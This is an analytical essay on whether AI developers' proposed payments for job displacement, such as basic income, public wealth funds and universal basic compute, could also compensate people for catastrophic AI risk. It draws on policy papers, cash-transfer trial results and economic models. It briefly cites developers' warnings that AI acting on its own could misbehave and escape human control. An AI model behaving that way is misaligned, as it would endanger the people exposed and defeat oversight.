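# Can payments for AI job loss also compensate for catastrophic AI risk?

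## What AI developers have offered, and for which harm

AI developers have proposed several ways to share the money AI makes with the public, including regular cash payments, a national fund that would own shares in AI firms, and personal allotments of computing power. Their executives present these proposals mainly as a response to job loss. Some of these executives also say that AI carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, an irreversible loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale. People who never agreed to that risk also bear it, and it is unclear whether payments for lost work would compensate them for it at all.

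Ruth, a hypothetical payroll clerk, may lose her job in the next few years because her employer gives her work to an AI system, or she may keep it at lower pay. She also faces a small chance of dying in a catastrophe caused by an AI system. Nobody asked her about either risk. If she loses her job, it will happen on a particular day and cost her a particular wage, and her brother, who repairs roofs, may keep his. Both of them are exposed to the risk of catastrophe, and they face it now, whether or not a catastrophe ever happens.

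Ruth's *displacement claim* is whatever she ought to receive, or others owe her, because AI takes her work or lowers her pay. Her *risk claim* is whatever a developer owes her for exposing her to the chance of catastrophe. If she has this claim, she has it whether or not the catastrophe happens. *Risk imposition* is exposing someone to a chance of harm without her consent. Many people would deny that Ruth has one or the other of these claims, and some would deny both. Separate names let us ask which claim a given payment is for.

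Ruth could also receive money on different grounds. If Congress taxes the owners of AI firms and sends every adult a monthly cheque, because otherwise a few people would end up with most of the wealth, that is *redistribution*. It moves income or wealth to make a distribution fairer, and nobody has to claim that the owners wronged Ruth. Philosophers place it under distributive justice, which concerns who should have how much. If a developer pays her because she lost her job to its product, or because its work put her life at some risk, that is *compensation*, a payment for a particular loss or exposure that the payer has to answer for. This falls under corrective justice, which concerns what one party owes another for a wrong or a loss it caused. Ruth might receive the same amount either way, but a government can stop redistributing once the distribution is fair enough, whereas a developer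 that pays compensation has conceded something about its own conduct.

### Altman's proposals, from equity to compute

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made the earliest proposal considered here in a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything". He reasoned that AI and robots would make goods and services far cheaper, because labour is the main cost at many points in the supply chain. This mattered to him because he thought redistribution alone would fail while living costs kept soaring. He also wanted redistribution, through a fund that would hold shares for the public. Nathan Gardels quotes the mechanism in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*: each year the government would tax companies above a certain valuation at 2.5% of their market value, payable in shares.

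That levy is based on a firm's size and takes no account of any harm the firm has done. A company worth $200 billion would transfer $5 billion in shares in a year whether it had put nobody out of work or eliminated all the jobs in a thousand payroll offices. If each year's transfer came to 2.5% of the company and the public kept every share, the public would own about 22% of it after ten years. This is redistribution on a large scale, and Ruth would get her part of it as a citizen, with or without her job.

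In May 2024, on the *All-In* podcast, Altman suggested a variant, universal basic compute, in which everyone would receive a share of AI computing power to use, sell or give away. It appealed to him because people would own part of what AI produces, whereas a cash grant gives them only a fixed sum. In 2026 he gave a related reason, that the richest companies and individuals will dominate access to computing if it stays scarce (Lagonsin, 2026, *OpenAI warns of AI shock & calls for public debate*).

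By then Altman had become less supportive of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, without a work requirement or means test. He had helped fund a $14 million study of cash payments by the research group OpenResearch, but he told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, in an interview, "I no longer believe in universal basic income as much as I once did." JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* reports the remark and his growing interest in "collective ownership". According to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*, he said that a fixed payment can be useful, but that AI will upset the balance between labour and capital, and people will then need a common stake in the gains. Press accounts disagree about when he said this. The podcast listing for The Most Interesting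 Thing in AI's *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026) gives the date as April 29.

His forecasts about work have also shifted. In March, Fortune (2026) recalled that he had called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer", though he also expected trouble in the near term. By late May, in *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*, Schneid (2026) was asking what had changed. If Altman's later view is right, Ruth may never be owed compensation for displacement, but she is as exposed to catastrophe as before. His argument for ownership would still hold, because it requires only that more of the economy's income go to capital, which could happen even if Ruth keeps her job.

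### The two halves of OpenAI's paper

OpenAI published its fullest proposal on April 6, 2026, in a short paper titled "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". The company wrote it with superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary OpenAI published alongside the paper, lists eleven proposals for building an open economy, most of which concern who gains from AI, and nine for building a resilient society, most of which concern how to keep dangerous systems and the people who use them in check.

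All of OpenAI's proposals that would give Ruth money come under the open economy. One is a public wealth fund, a national investment fund whose returns would go to all citizens. For its "adaptive safety nets", OpenAI would first get existing programmes such as unemployment insurance and Social Security working properly, then have cash, training and wage insurance expand automatically when disruption from AI passes set thresholds. It would shift taxes toward capital and AI-driven gains to keep public programmes solvent, and it wants workers to receive some of the productivity gains as better pay or shorter hours. The Decoder highlighted pilot programmes for a four-day week with no loss of pay.

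The extra safety-net support would begin only once AI had disrupted the labour market past some threshold. The wealth fund would pay out when its investments did well, so Ruth could receive money from it even in a year when nobody had lost a job. In the text that Gardels quotes, OpenAI says the fund is meant to let people "directly share in the upside" of AI-driven growth, whatever wealth they start with. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide together who would put up the capital.

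That gap affects whether the fund counts as compensation. A Fortune (2026) article on Senator Bernie Sanders's separate plan for a public fund invested in AI included a warning that government shareholding would not necessarily make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause. The warning also applies to OpenAI's version. If taxpayers bought the shares at the market price, citizens would get a return on their own money and the developers would give up nothing.

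OpenAI's proposals for a resilient society include no payments to the public. OpenAI proposes audits before and after release for a narrow set of highly capable models that pose national security risks. It also proposes "containment playbooks", or coordinated plans for limiting the harm from a dangerous or uncontrolled system. Companies would report failures and near misses to the authorities, much as airlines do, and an international network of AI institutes would share information about risks and respond to crises. If these measures worked, they would make Ruth safer by making a catastrophe less likely or smaller, but nobody would owe her compensation for the remaining risk.

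One passage does bring her two harms together. OpenAI lists economic disruption under the paper's guiding principle "Mitigate risks", alongside misuse in cybersecurity and biology and the loss of control over increasingly powerful systems. Someone could read that as counting these harms together. But the remedies OpenAI names there are institutions, technical safeguards and governance frameworks, and it mentions cash only in the other half of the plan.

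### Amodei's graduated support and Musk's high income

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published his own programme, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on June 10, 2026. Its first section deals with public safety and its second with jobs and taxes. He models his safety proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would examine every AI model above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

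For job loss, he first wants better statistics, then incentives that slow the losses, such as wage insurance, which would cover the difference in salary when a worker has to take a lower-paid job. Long-term income support would come last, and only if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. He suggests UBI as one form of this support, funded by taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. His reason is that very fast growth may come with very high inequality, in which case the hard problem will be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits".

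Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties support to the level of unemployment. In its 10% scenario, the priority is expanded unemployment insurance, with extra help for the hardest-hit sectors and relief for basic needs. It discusses basic income and wealth funds only for unprecedented levels of unemployment. Ruth could therefore lose her job early and get a larger version of what laid-off workers already receive. Anthropic has also committed an initial $200 million of its own money, which does not go to displaced workers; Fortune (2026) describes it as an investment in research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

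Amodei had earlier put some of the duty on employers. In a January essay covered by Fortune (2026), he argued that businesses have an obligation to find new roles for employees whose jobs AI disrupts, and should not simply fire them. That makes the employer responsible for Ruth's job and the developer at most an adviser to its customers.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, makes the largest and least specific promise. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) collects his predictions that work will become optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in as few as 10, that poverty will disappear, and that there will be "universal high income". In the remarks Knight quotes, Musk does not say who would pay or how. His promise reads as a forecast of plenty that Ruth could not hold anyone to, and he does not suggest that anyone would owe it to her.

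### Whether any of this is payment for the risk

Developers spoke openly about catastrophic risk in 2026. Amodei wrote that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks already visible, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own were perhaps not far behind. In extreme cases, he wrote, such misbehaviour could threaten humanity. In principles that Gardels reproduces, OpenAI listed losing control of powerful systems among the "serious risks" of the transition to superintelligence and warned that people will be harmed without effective mitigation.

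OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman and Musk do not offer payments as compensation for catastrophic risk in any of the proposals above, though some executive may have said otherwise elsewhere. In the two detailed documents, OpenAI and Amodei propose testing, auditing and containment to address catastrophe, and they bring up money when discussing work, or growth and who shares in it.

The developers' proposals may not offer compensation for job loss either, in the strict sense. Wage insurance comes close because it would make up a specific loss, but Amodei lists it among public incentives and does not say that developers should fund it because they caused the loss. His clearest example of a developer paying for its effects on other people concerns a more modest harm, the higher electricity prices that data centres can cause. He thinks AI companies should absorb the increases, and writes that Anthropic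 has pledged to do so. This example has all the parts of compensation: an identifiable cost, people who bear it, and a company that accepts it should pay. He does not extend this reasoning to the risk of catastrophe, which the same people also bear without having chosen it, though that risk is much harder to measure than a rise in electricity bills.

The idea of using the same payments for job loss and catastrophic risk comes from outside these companies' proposals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, proposed a Risk Compensation Principle, under which people put at risk by someone else's activity should be compensated for the probable harm. Combined with a plan to share AI's profits broadly, such as the Windfall Clause (a proposal that AI firms commit in advance to giving away a large part of any extremely high profits), the principle suggests that the same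 money could serve both purposes. Amodei thanks Dafoe, among others, for comments on his essay but does not take up the idea.

A commentator in Prospect has made a hostile version of the same link. The article discussed proposals for a national AI fund, with which Donald Trump, Sanders and Altman had all expressed some agreement. The commentator suspected that AI companies back such a fund to keep regulators away, and called it "maybe even" a bribe. A bribe would differ from compensation, in which a developer would acknowledge Ruth's exposure and try to make up for it. The developer would instead be paying her not to object, and her exposure might well grow as a result.

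### The dispute over OpenAI's motives

Several critics read OpenAI's paper in roughly that way. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that its ideas amount to fundamental social changes that are politically hard to achieve and will not happen by themselves. On that reading, he wrote, the paper is "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Goldman (2026), who quotes him in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, also found milder critics. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the paper a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. But he objected that Leading the Future, a political action committee whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's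 AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

The most detailed evidence comes from California. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, compares OpenAI's paper with SB 1047, a state bill that would have required third-party audits of the most capable models, incident reports and safety protocols before release, and would have set up a public computing cluster. OpenAI's paper contains similar proposals for most of these. Yet OpenAI opposed the bill, and after the legislature passed it, the company lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to the details or to a single state making the rules. He doesn't find this explanation persuasive, partly because, by his account, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the safety of superintelligent systems but gave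 it only 1–2%.

He also reads the resilience half of the paper to mean that companies would test their models before release, but governments and the public would do much of the work of guarding against them afterwards. If that is right, Ruth would bear the risk and also pay, through her taxes, part of the cost of containing it. To count as compensation for exposure, a dividend from the wealth fund would have to cover both, and OpenAI has not said that the dividend is meant to cover either. The company's support for a liability shield for AI developers does not ease the suspicion.

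The record on SB 1047 is good evidence that OpenAI has fought binding versions of rules it endorses in general terms, but weaker evidence about why the company wrote the paper. A firm can sincerely want both a wealth fund and light regulation. Leicht's phrase covers that case as well as the cynical one, because even a sincere proposal can draw attention away from rules that legislators could pass this year. The position of Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, seems about right. She told Goldman that OpenAI has the most at stake in how the conversation turns out, which she saw as a reason to make sure the conversation OpenAI began doesn't also end with it, rather than a reason to dismiss the document.

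Goldman's article has no reply from OpenAI. The closest OpenAI came to an answer was when the company and Altman explained the timing of the paper, which doesn't address the complaint about lobbying. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to refine or challenge them. Altman told Axios, in remarks that Brave New Coin repeats, that some of the ideas would be good and some bad, but that OpenAI felt a sense of urgency. Lagonsin reports that Altman argued at the launch discussion that people make better decisions when the public and its leaders have had longer to debate them.

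Leicht suggested that it would count as an answer if OpenAI and its peers put the industry's political money and lobbying skill behind the agenda. OpenAI itself promised less: research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and a workshop in Washington. By June 9 it had received more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and begun reviewing potential grant recipients.

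## How well cash, capital and compute would answer job loss

Cash has the most evidence behind it, and OpenAI paid for a good part of that evidence. In the OpenResearch Unconditional Cash Study, two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. The amounts were assigned at random, and nobody had to do anything for the money, not even answer the researchers' surveys.

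The payments total about $39.6 million, so the $14 million that JBizNews credits to Altman can have covered only part of the cost. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the total through OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*. That article does not separate Altman's money from the company's. Research grants, some of them from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, paid for the design and analysis.

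### What $1,000 a month did

The participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in northern Illinois or north central Texas, in counties that included Chicago, Dallas and some rural areas. Their household incomes in 2019 were no more than three times the federal poverty level and averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised the average by about 40%. About 58% of participants had a job at the start. The organisers left out households on federal disability benefits and people in subsidised housing, so that no one would lose those benefits because of the payments. Even so, 32% of the sample had a disability, according to Pathways to Work, a US government summary of the study.

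People who got $1,000 a month worked a little less. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) estimates that recipients' other income fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the comparison group. Recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked about 1.4 hours a week less. Their partners cut back by a similar amount. For every dollar paid out, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents.

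These estimates are fairly noisy. The employment figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so its 95% range is about 0.5 to 7 points. The range for hours is roughly 0.2 to 2.6 a week. The employment result also depends on the records used. The surveys alone show a fall of 2.2 points, while employers' reports to state unemployment insurance agencies show a fall of 6.6. Those reports miss gig and contract work, and the researchers prefer the pooled figure of 3.9. The $1,800 figure also combines several measures, and another version of Vivalt and colleagues' abstract gives about $2,000.

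Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not end up in better jobs, and the researchers could rule out a wage rise of more than 60 cents. Their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months. They showed more interest in starting a business but were no more likely to have started one. They felt better in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. Vivalt and colleagues report a similar pattern in the companion papers, for stress and mental health (Miller and others) and for people's own ratings of their finances (Bartik and others).

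Recipients also spent nearly all the money. Bartik and others' best estimate is that recipients ended up with about $1,000 more net debt than the comparison group, though a gain of $5,000 is within the range of uncertainty.

Both sides of the basic income debate have claimed these results as support. Gerena (2024), who runs UpTogether, a non-profit that distributes cash, objects in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted* to the common conclusion that guaranteed income makes people "less productive". But Dossier's *UBI For AI Is The Wrong Answer To A Manufactured Dilemma* calls the data from American pilots "incredibly damning", because people worked less and started few businesses.

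Whether a payment tempts people to leave jobs they could have kept matters less to someone in Ruth's position once her employer has cut the job. She needs to know how much of her pay it would replace. Suppose she earns $48,000 a year. The $12,000 a year that raised a typical household's income by 40% in the study would replace a quarter of Ruth's pay if she lost her job and found no other.

### What the study can show about displacement

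Altman's belief that AI would replace workers was a large part of why the study happened, but the researchers designed it to answer a different question. *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, the analysis plan by Vivalt, Bartik and colleagues, describes regular cash as a way to fight poverty. They recruited people because they had low incomes, and although some had no job, none were chosen because software had taken it. A payroll clerk with a mortgage and fifteen years' experience who loses her job to AI may respond quite differently to the same payments, so the study provides little evidence about workers like her.

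The payments were also temporary. Participants knew the end date, and the organisers reminded them of it repeatedly in the final year. Someone who will receive payments for only three years has a good reason to keep her job. With payments for life, she might leave it, or she might risk a long course of training that would make no sense with only three years of payments. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. But the fall in income grew during the study, which is some reason to expect permanent payments to have a bigger effect on work.

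The trial also cannot show the effects of paying people on a national scale. Its thousand recipients, spread over nineteen counties, were too few to move rents, prices or wages, and nobody's taxes rose to pay them. The 29 cents therefore cannot usefully be multiplied by the cost of a national programme to predict that Americans would earn over a trillion dollars less. Most recipients of a national payment would not be poor, employers would have to respond to a smaller supply of workers, and somebody would have to pay the tax. A trial that paid everyone in a few isolated towns would capture some of the local effects, but it could not reproduce an economy in which AI had lowered the demand for office work everywhere.

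Other American trials have the same limits and paid smaller sums. Vivalt and colleagues describe one in Chelsea, Massachusetts, which paid $400 a month for nine months, and another that paid new mothers $333 a month. Neither had a detectable effect on employment. In Compton, California, households received about $450 a month for two years, and their income from other sources fell moderately. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) review a much wider set of pilots, but their definition covers any regular, unconditional cash payment, so a programme can meet it without enrolling anyone who has lost a job to automation.

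The OpenResearch study measured income, employment and hours, job quality, job search, time use, education, business activity, spending, debt, moves, marriage, health and well-being. None of these outcomes concerns exposure to catastrophic risk. The closest measure was willingness to take financial risks, which rose among recipients. The study therefore provides some evidence about one part of Ruth's displacement claim, but none about what would satisfy her risk claim.

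### What a monthly payment would cost

Dossier puts the cost of paying every American $1,000 a month at roughly $4 trillion a year, which is about right for some 340 million people at $12,000 each. The net cost would be lower, because the government would recover some of the money in tax from better-off recipients and might close some existing programmes. Poorer countries could afford much less. Mint's *Safety net cue*, an October 2026 editorial, estimates that even ₹1,000 a month for Indian adults below the income-tax threshold would cost more than ₹11 trillion a year, and concludes that the economy must first grow vastly.

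Governments might also have less to spend just when they needed more. RAND's *Infinite Potential* summarises 26 tabletop games in which former officials, business leaders and researchers worked through AI crises. Players expected income tax revenue to shrink and demand for public spending to rise as people lost work. This is informed opinion rather than measurement, but the mechanism is simple. When Ruth loses her job, the government stops collecting tax on her salary and she can claim public support.

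How productive would AI have to be to cover the bill? Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, built a model to answer this for a transfer worth 11% of GDP, a common estimate of the size of a UBI. In a US economy of about $30 trillion, that is some $3.3 trillion a year. Put simply, the condition is:

γ\* = [ b / (Θ × (1 − c) × M) ]^σ

Here γ\* is how many times more productive AI must be than pre-AI automation at the tasks machines can do. The transfer as a share of GDP is b, and Θ is the share of AI's capital income that the public captures through taxes or ownership. Operating and compliance costs take a share c. M combines the share of tasks open to automation, the capital stock and the general level of technology. The exponent σ, set at 0.66, reflects how easily the economy can substitute one task for another.

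With public capture at roughly 15%, about the current level, AI would have to be five to seven times as productive as earlier automation. Raising capture to 33% lowers that threshold to about 3.2 times, but raising it further, even to full nationalisation, makes less difference. For a transfer of 5% of GDP, AI would have to be about 3.3 times as productive at current capture, or 1.9 times at 33%.

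Nayebi intends this as a stress test. He assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work, and he doesn't forecast when any threshold will be reached. The formula still shows that employers can lay people off long before the government can afford to support them. If AI were only twice as productive as earlier automation, Ruth's employer might already replace her, but with capture unchanged, the formula would support a transfer of only about 2.3% of GDP, roughly a fifth of the full benchmark.

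A government could make up part of the shortfall by changing what it taxes. *Token Taxes*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes a surcharge on each use of an AI model, which the seller would collect at the point of sale. The tax would apply where people use AI rather than where the servers are, so India could raise money from American models. But it would also apply to uses that put nobody out of work.

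A government could instead pay fewer people through a negative income tax, which gives money to people with low earnings and reduces the amount as their earnings rise. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, assesses 24 policies with an automated multi-agent system and recommends a strategy centered on this tax. If the tax guaranteed $12,000 and withdrew 50 cents for each dollar earned, Ruth would get nothing on her present salary, $12,000 if she lost her job, and $7,000 if she then found part-time work paying $10,000. She would not have to prove that AI caused her job loss. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who model the federal budget under several AI scenarios, likewise see special value in policies that work in any of them.

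This seems a better fit for displacement than a flat payment to everyone, because the money rises when wages fall. But the evidence for it is old. The US government ran four negative income tax experiments between 1968 and 1980, and Vivalt and colleagues list problems with them, including faulty randomisation and participants dropping out or misreporting their incomes. Also, $12,000 is only a quarter of what Ruth earned. Wage insurance of the kind Amodei suggests would match her loss more closely, but only if she found another job.

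### Owning a share of the capital

The case for ownership rests on the prediction that income will increasingly go to the owners of capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which output requires both physical capital and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. Once AI can do every essential task, thinking is no longer scarce. Growth then depends on how fast the economy can add computing hardware and robots, and the share of income that goes to this physical capital rises towards 100%.

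Few people own much capital. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies that target capital, or the income from it, could reduce inequality for long. They name two: universal basic capital, in which the government gives each person assets, and a UBI funded by capital taxes that rises with capital income. Their result is therefore an argument against a fixed cheque funded by taxes on wages, not for shares over cash in general. They state it for a world in which AI is aligned with human aims, so they assume that the catastrophe behind Ruth's risk claim doesn't happen.

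If shares pay out 4% a year, Ruth would need a $300,000 stake to receive $12,000 a year to live on. Giving the same stake to 340 million people would take about $100 trillion, more than three times what the US economy produces in a year. A public fund could reach that size only gradually, or after AI had made capital far more valuable. The recent gifts from AI firms are far smaller. Mint reports that Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund" for problems that AI causes, and that Musk intends to give every child in America one share in SpaceX. The paper suggests that such handouts may be a way to win people's support for AI.

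The form of payment determines who loses money if the market falls. With a fixed cash payment, the government bears the loss, because it owes Ruth the same amount whatever happens to AI profits. With a public fund, all citizens share the loss through a smaller dividend. With personal shares, Ruth bears the loss alone, and if the rules let her sell, she may do so when prices are low.

The advantage of shares is that they could gain value for the same reason Ruth lost her wage. But this works only if the money that used to pay her becomes profit at a firm she partly owns, and competition might turn it into lower prices instead. Nayebi encounters a similar problem, since opening up concentrated AI markets may make them fairer but can shrink the pool of profit available to share. In a worse case, an AI boom collapses and causes a recession, and Ruth loses her job and her dividend in the same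 year.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) focuses more on power than on returns. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do nearly all human work.) With a UBI, people control capital only through the governments they elect. A public fund adds a shareholder's vote, which the state casts for them, and basic capital lets them cast that vote themselves. People who favour ownership worry that elites will have less reason to keep paying citizens whose labour they no longer need. Trammell and Ho take seriously the reply that every rich country already supports many people whose work the market does not value, above all the elderly.

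They also ask why the state should hand out shares when people could buy shares with their cash. One of their answers is that many people would save too little. The OpenResearch results fit this, since recipients saved almost nothing on net, but I would not put much weight on this evidence because people on $29,900 a year had urgent uses for the money. Their other two answers, which don't depend on people saving too little, are that widespread ownership protects everybody against concentrated power and that a large fund can make investments that small savers cannot.

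In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay from the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) compare eleven policies by four standards: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, feasibility, and durability across different scenarios. Cash and capital look good by different standards. A government can send cheques within months, which people can use to pay the rent. Ownership takes decades to build up, but would be harder for a later parliament to cancel. Cash matters more for Ruth, because she may lose her job in the next few years.

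### Whether compute could stand in for a wage

Compute is the hardest of the three to live on, because Ruth would first have to turn it into money. She could use it herself, perhaps to run a small bookkeeping business, but her old employer and everyone else with an allotment would have the same tools. If she sold it, her income would depend on the price. Suppose her allotment sold for $1,000 a month in the first year, and the price then fell by three quarters. She would receive $250 a month and still have the same rent to pay.

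How well compute would make up for a lost job depends largely on what people would receive. Black Enterprise's *Here's How Tech Leaders Envision The World After AI Wipes Out Millions* (2026) describes basic compute as guaranteed access to computing power and AI tools. Altman's version is a share of the computing power. The difference matters in the model that Growiec and colleagues use, where hardware counts as physical capital and AI services are a separate input. If AI remains a tool that people need to direct, the share of income going to AI services falls towards zero. If AI can do everything, hardware and robots take nearly all the income, leaving very little for AI services. A right to use AI would therefore bring Ruth a shrinking share of the economy, whereas a claim on the machines would keep or increase its share. Still, a small share of a much larger economy might be worth having.

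Owning a share of the machines is much like owning a share in a company that rents them out, with similar market risk and the added risk that chips become obsolete. Compute is no easier to fund, either. A developer could supply it from its own data centres without any new tax, but while compute is scarce, the developer would lose the revenue it could have earned by selling those hours. If a government bought the compute instead, taxpayers would pay the market price, and the government could have given recipients that money as cash.

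In August 2026, Black Enterprise still listed basic compute among the ideas proposed by tech leaders and others, and mentioned no trial of it. A trial on the OpenResearch model would show how people use an allotment and how many sell it. It could not show what the allotment is worth as a wage, because a few thousand sellers would get today's price, and the price is uncertain once everyone has compute to sell.

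## The case that one payment can answer both claims

Suppose that AI developers paid everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. Ruth could lose her $48,000 payroll job and keep something close to her old standard of living, and her brother would get the same money while still repairing roofs. The developers could then fairly ask what more they owed either of them for the risk of catastrophe. People who think one payment can answer both claims would say that nothing more was owed. They can appeal to fairness towards the people exposed, to what those people stand to gain from AI, and to the possibility that sharing the profits makes a catastrophe less likely.

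### A share for everyone exposed

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) make the fairness argument in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, using the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If a superintelligent machine destroys humanity, she dies too, although she had no part in building it and nobody asked her permission. They argue that fairness therefore requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well. On their view, anyone who already gives fairness some weight should want an AI programme to compensate everybody it puts at risk, or share benefits with them, and that includes at least every human alive when the dangerous transition happens.

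Many of the developers' proposals would fail this test. A catastrophe would kill both Ruth and the girl, but a national wealth fund would pay a dividend only to Ruth, because she is a citizen.

The Risk Compensation Principle extends the argument beyond AI: policymakers should consider payment for the probable harm from any risky activity. Usually we compensate people only after they are harmed. A driver who hits Ruth pays her hospital bill, but drivers who only pass too close to her pay nothing. That works well enough because Ruth survives to make a claim and the driver has insurance. Bostrom and colleagues think the case for paying people for the risk is strongest when they couldn't be compensated afterwards, because they would be dead or the culprit couldn't afford it. A catastrophe caused by AI could easily leave the victims dead and the developer bankrupt. In that case, they could only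 have been compensated beforehand, while they were exposed to the risk.

The girl's share does not quite meet that standard, because she gets it only if the technology succeeds. Developers might expose her to danger for twenty years without causing a disaster or making a fortune, perhaps because competition kept their profits low. She would then receive nothing for having borne the risk. Her grandmother might die of old age before any money arrived. A defender of the scheme could reply that the girl holds a claim on an uncertain fortune from the moment she is exposed, and that this claim is worth something today, as shares in an unprofitable start-up are. That is a fair reply if the promise is legally binding and she can sell her claim or leave it to her family. Otherwise the scheme should pay a modest amount from the start and more if the profits come.

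Bostrom and colleagues warn in a footnote that charging a firm for the harm it does to outsiders, without crediting it for the benefits, could produce worse incentives than ignoring both. Suppose a project would earn a firm $3 billion, bring outsiders $10 billion in benefits, and impose expected harm on them worth $4 billion. The world would be $9 billion better off with the project, but if the firm had to pay for all the harm and got no credit for the benefits, it would lose $1 billion and give the project up. The footnote is meant to protect useful experiments, but it also supports the case for a single payment. If regulators should count the good that a risky activity does for outsiders, then a developer can ask them to count the income it has given Ruth.

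It is less clear that Bostrom and colleagues would accept that, because they keep the two kinds of payment apart. Under the heading "universal benefit", they say that everyone who is alive at the transition, or whom it could harm, should get some share of the gains, which they describe as compensation for the risk. Income guarantees appear under a different heading, "epsilon-magnanimity" (epsilon is the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity), which is the idea that an extremely rich society should pay for basic welfare and many other good things when they would cost it almost nothing. Their reasons for this have little to do with exposure to risk. They argue that few people object to such spending except on grounds of cost, that many would like to see it, and that anyone with a minimal sense of charity would support it.

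The $40,000 income is their example of how cheap generosity could become. World output would have to grow 50- to 75-fold before 5% of it could pay for that income, excellent healthcare and other services for everyone. That is about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so growth at that pace would take some two hundred years, though they expect superintelligence to make it much faster.

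One payment could satisfy both aims as Bostrom and colleagues word them, and nothing in their paper requires two. A $40,000 income for everyone would keep Ruth out of poverty and give everyone exposed to the risk a share of the gains. But the right amount depends on different facts for each aim. If the chance of catastrophe doubled from 5% to 10%, the cost of keeping Ruth out of poverty would stay the same, while a share commensurate with the risk would have to grow. A millionaire doesn't need an income guarantee, but she has been exposed to as much risk as Ruth. A payment designed only to prevent poverty might therefore just happen to be large enough to compensate for the risk.

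### An expected gain and an agreed one

AI may improve Ruth's prospects even after she allows for the chance that it kills her. If it does, and if its benefits can be counted against its risks, then on this argument developers have given her more than they took, and she has no loss to compensate.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) has the boldest numbers for this argument, although it is about when to launch superintelligence and does not discuss compensation. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a heart patient who will otherwise die of her disease, while some critics compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

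In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much medicine improves. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, it would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would go back up to 67%.

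Ruth's gain depends on whether she gets the medicine. Say she has 40 years left and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If superintelligence would extend that to 60 years, her remaining life expectancy rises to 57. If only rich people can afford the treatments, it falls to 38, because she has taken on the risk and received nothing for it. Under the more modest assumption of 20 extra years, she comes out ahead only if her chance of being treated is at least about one in ten. Under the 1,400-year assumption, a chance of one in 650 would be enough.

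Bostrom says that the question of who benefits, as opposed to when, lies largely outside his paper. A single payment could affect who benefits. If a basic income or a share in AI firms replaced Ruth's wages and also let her buy the treatment, it would turn her expected loss into an expected gain, and the developers would not need a separate fund for the risk. But if the treatment became as cheap as aspirin, Ruth would gain without any payment. The argument then implies that the developers owe her nothing for the risk, and it gives them no reason to make the payment it was meant to support.

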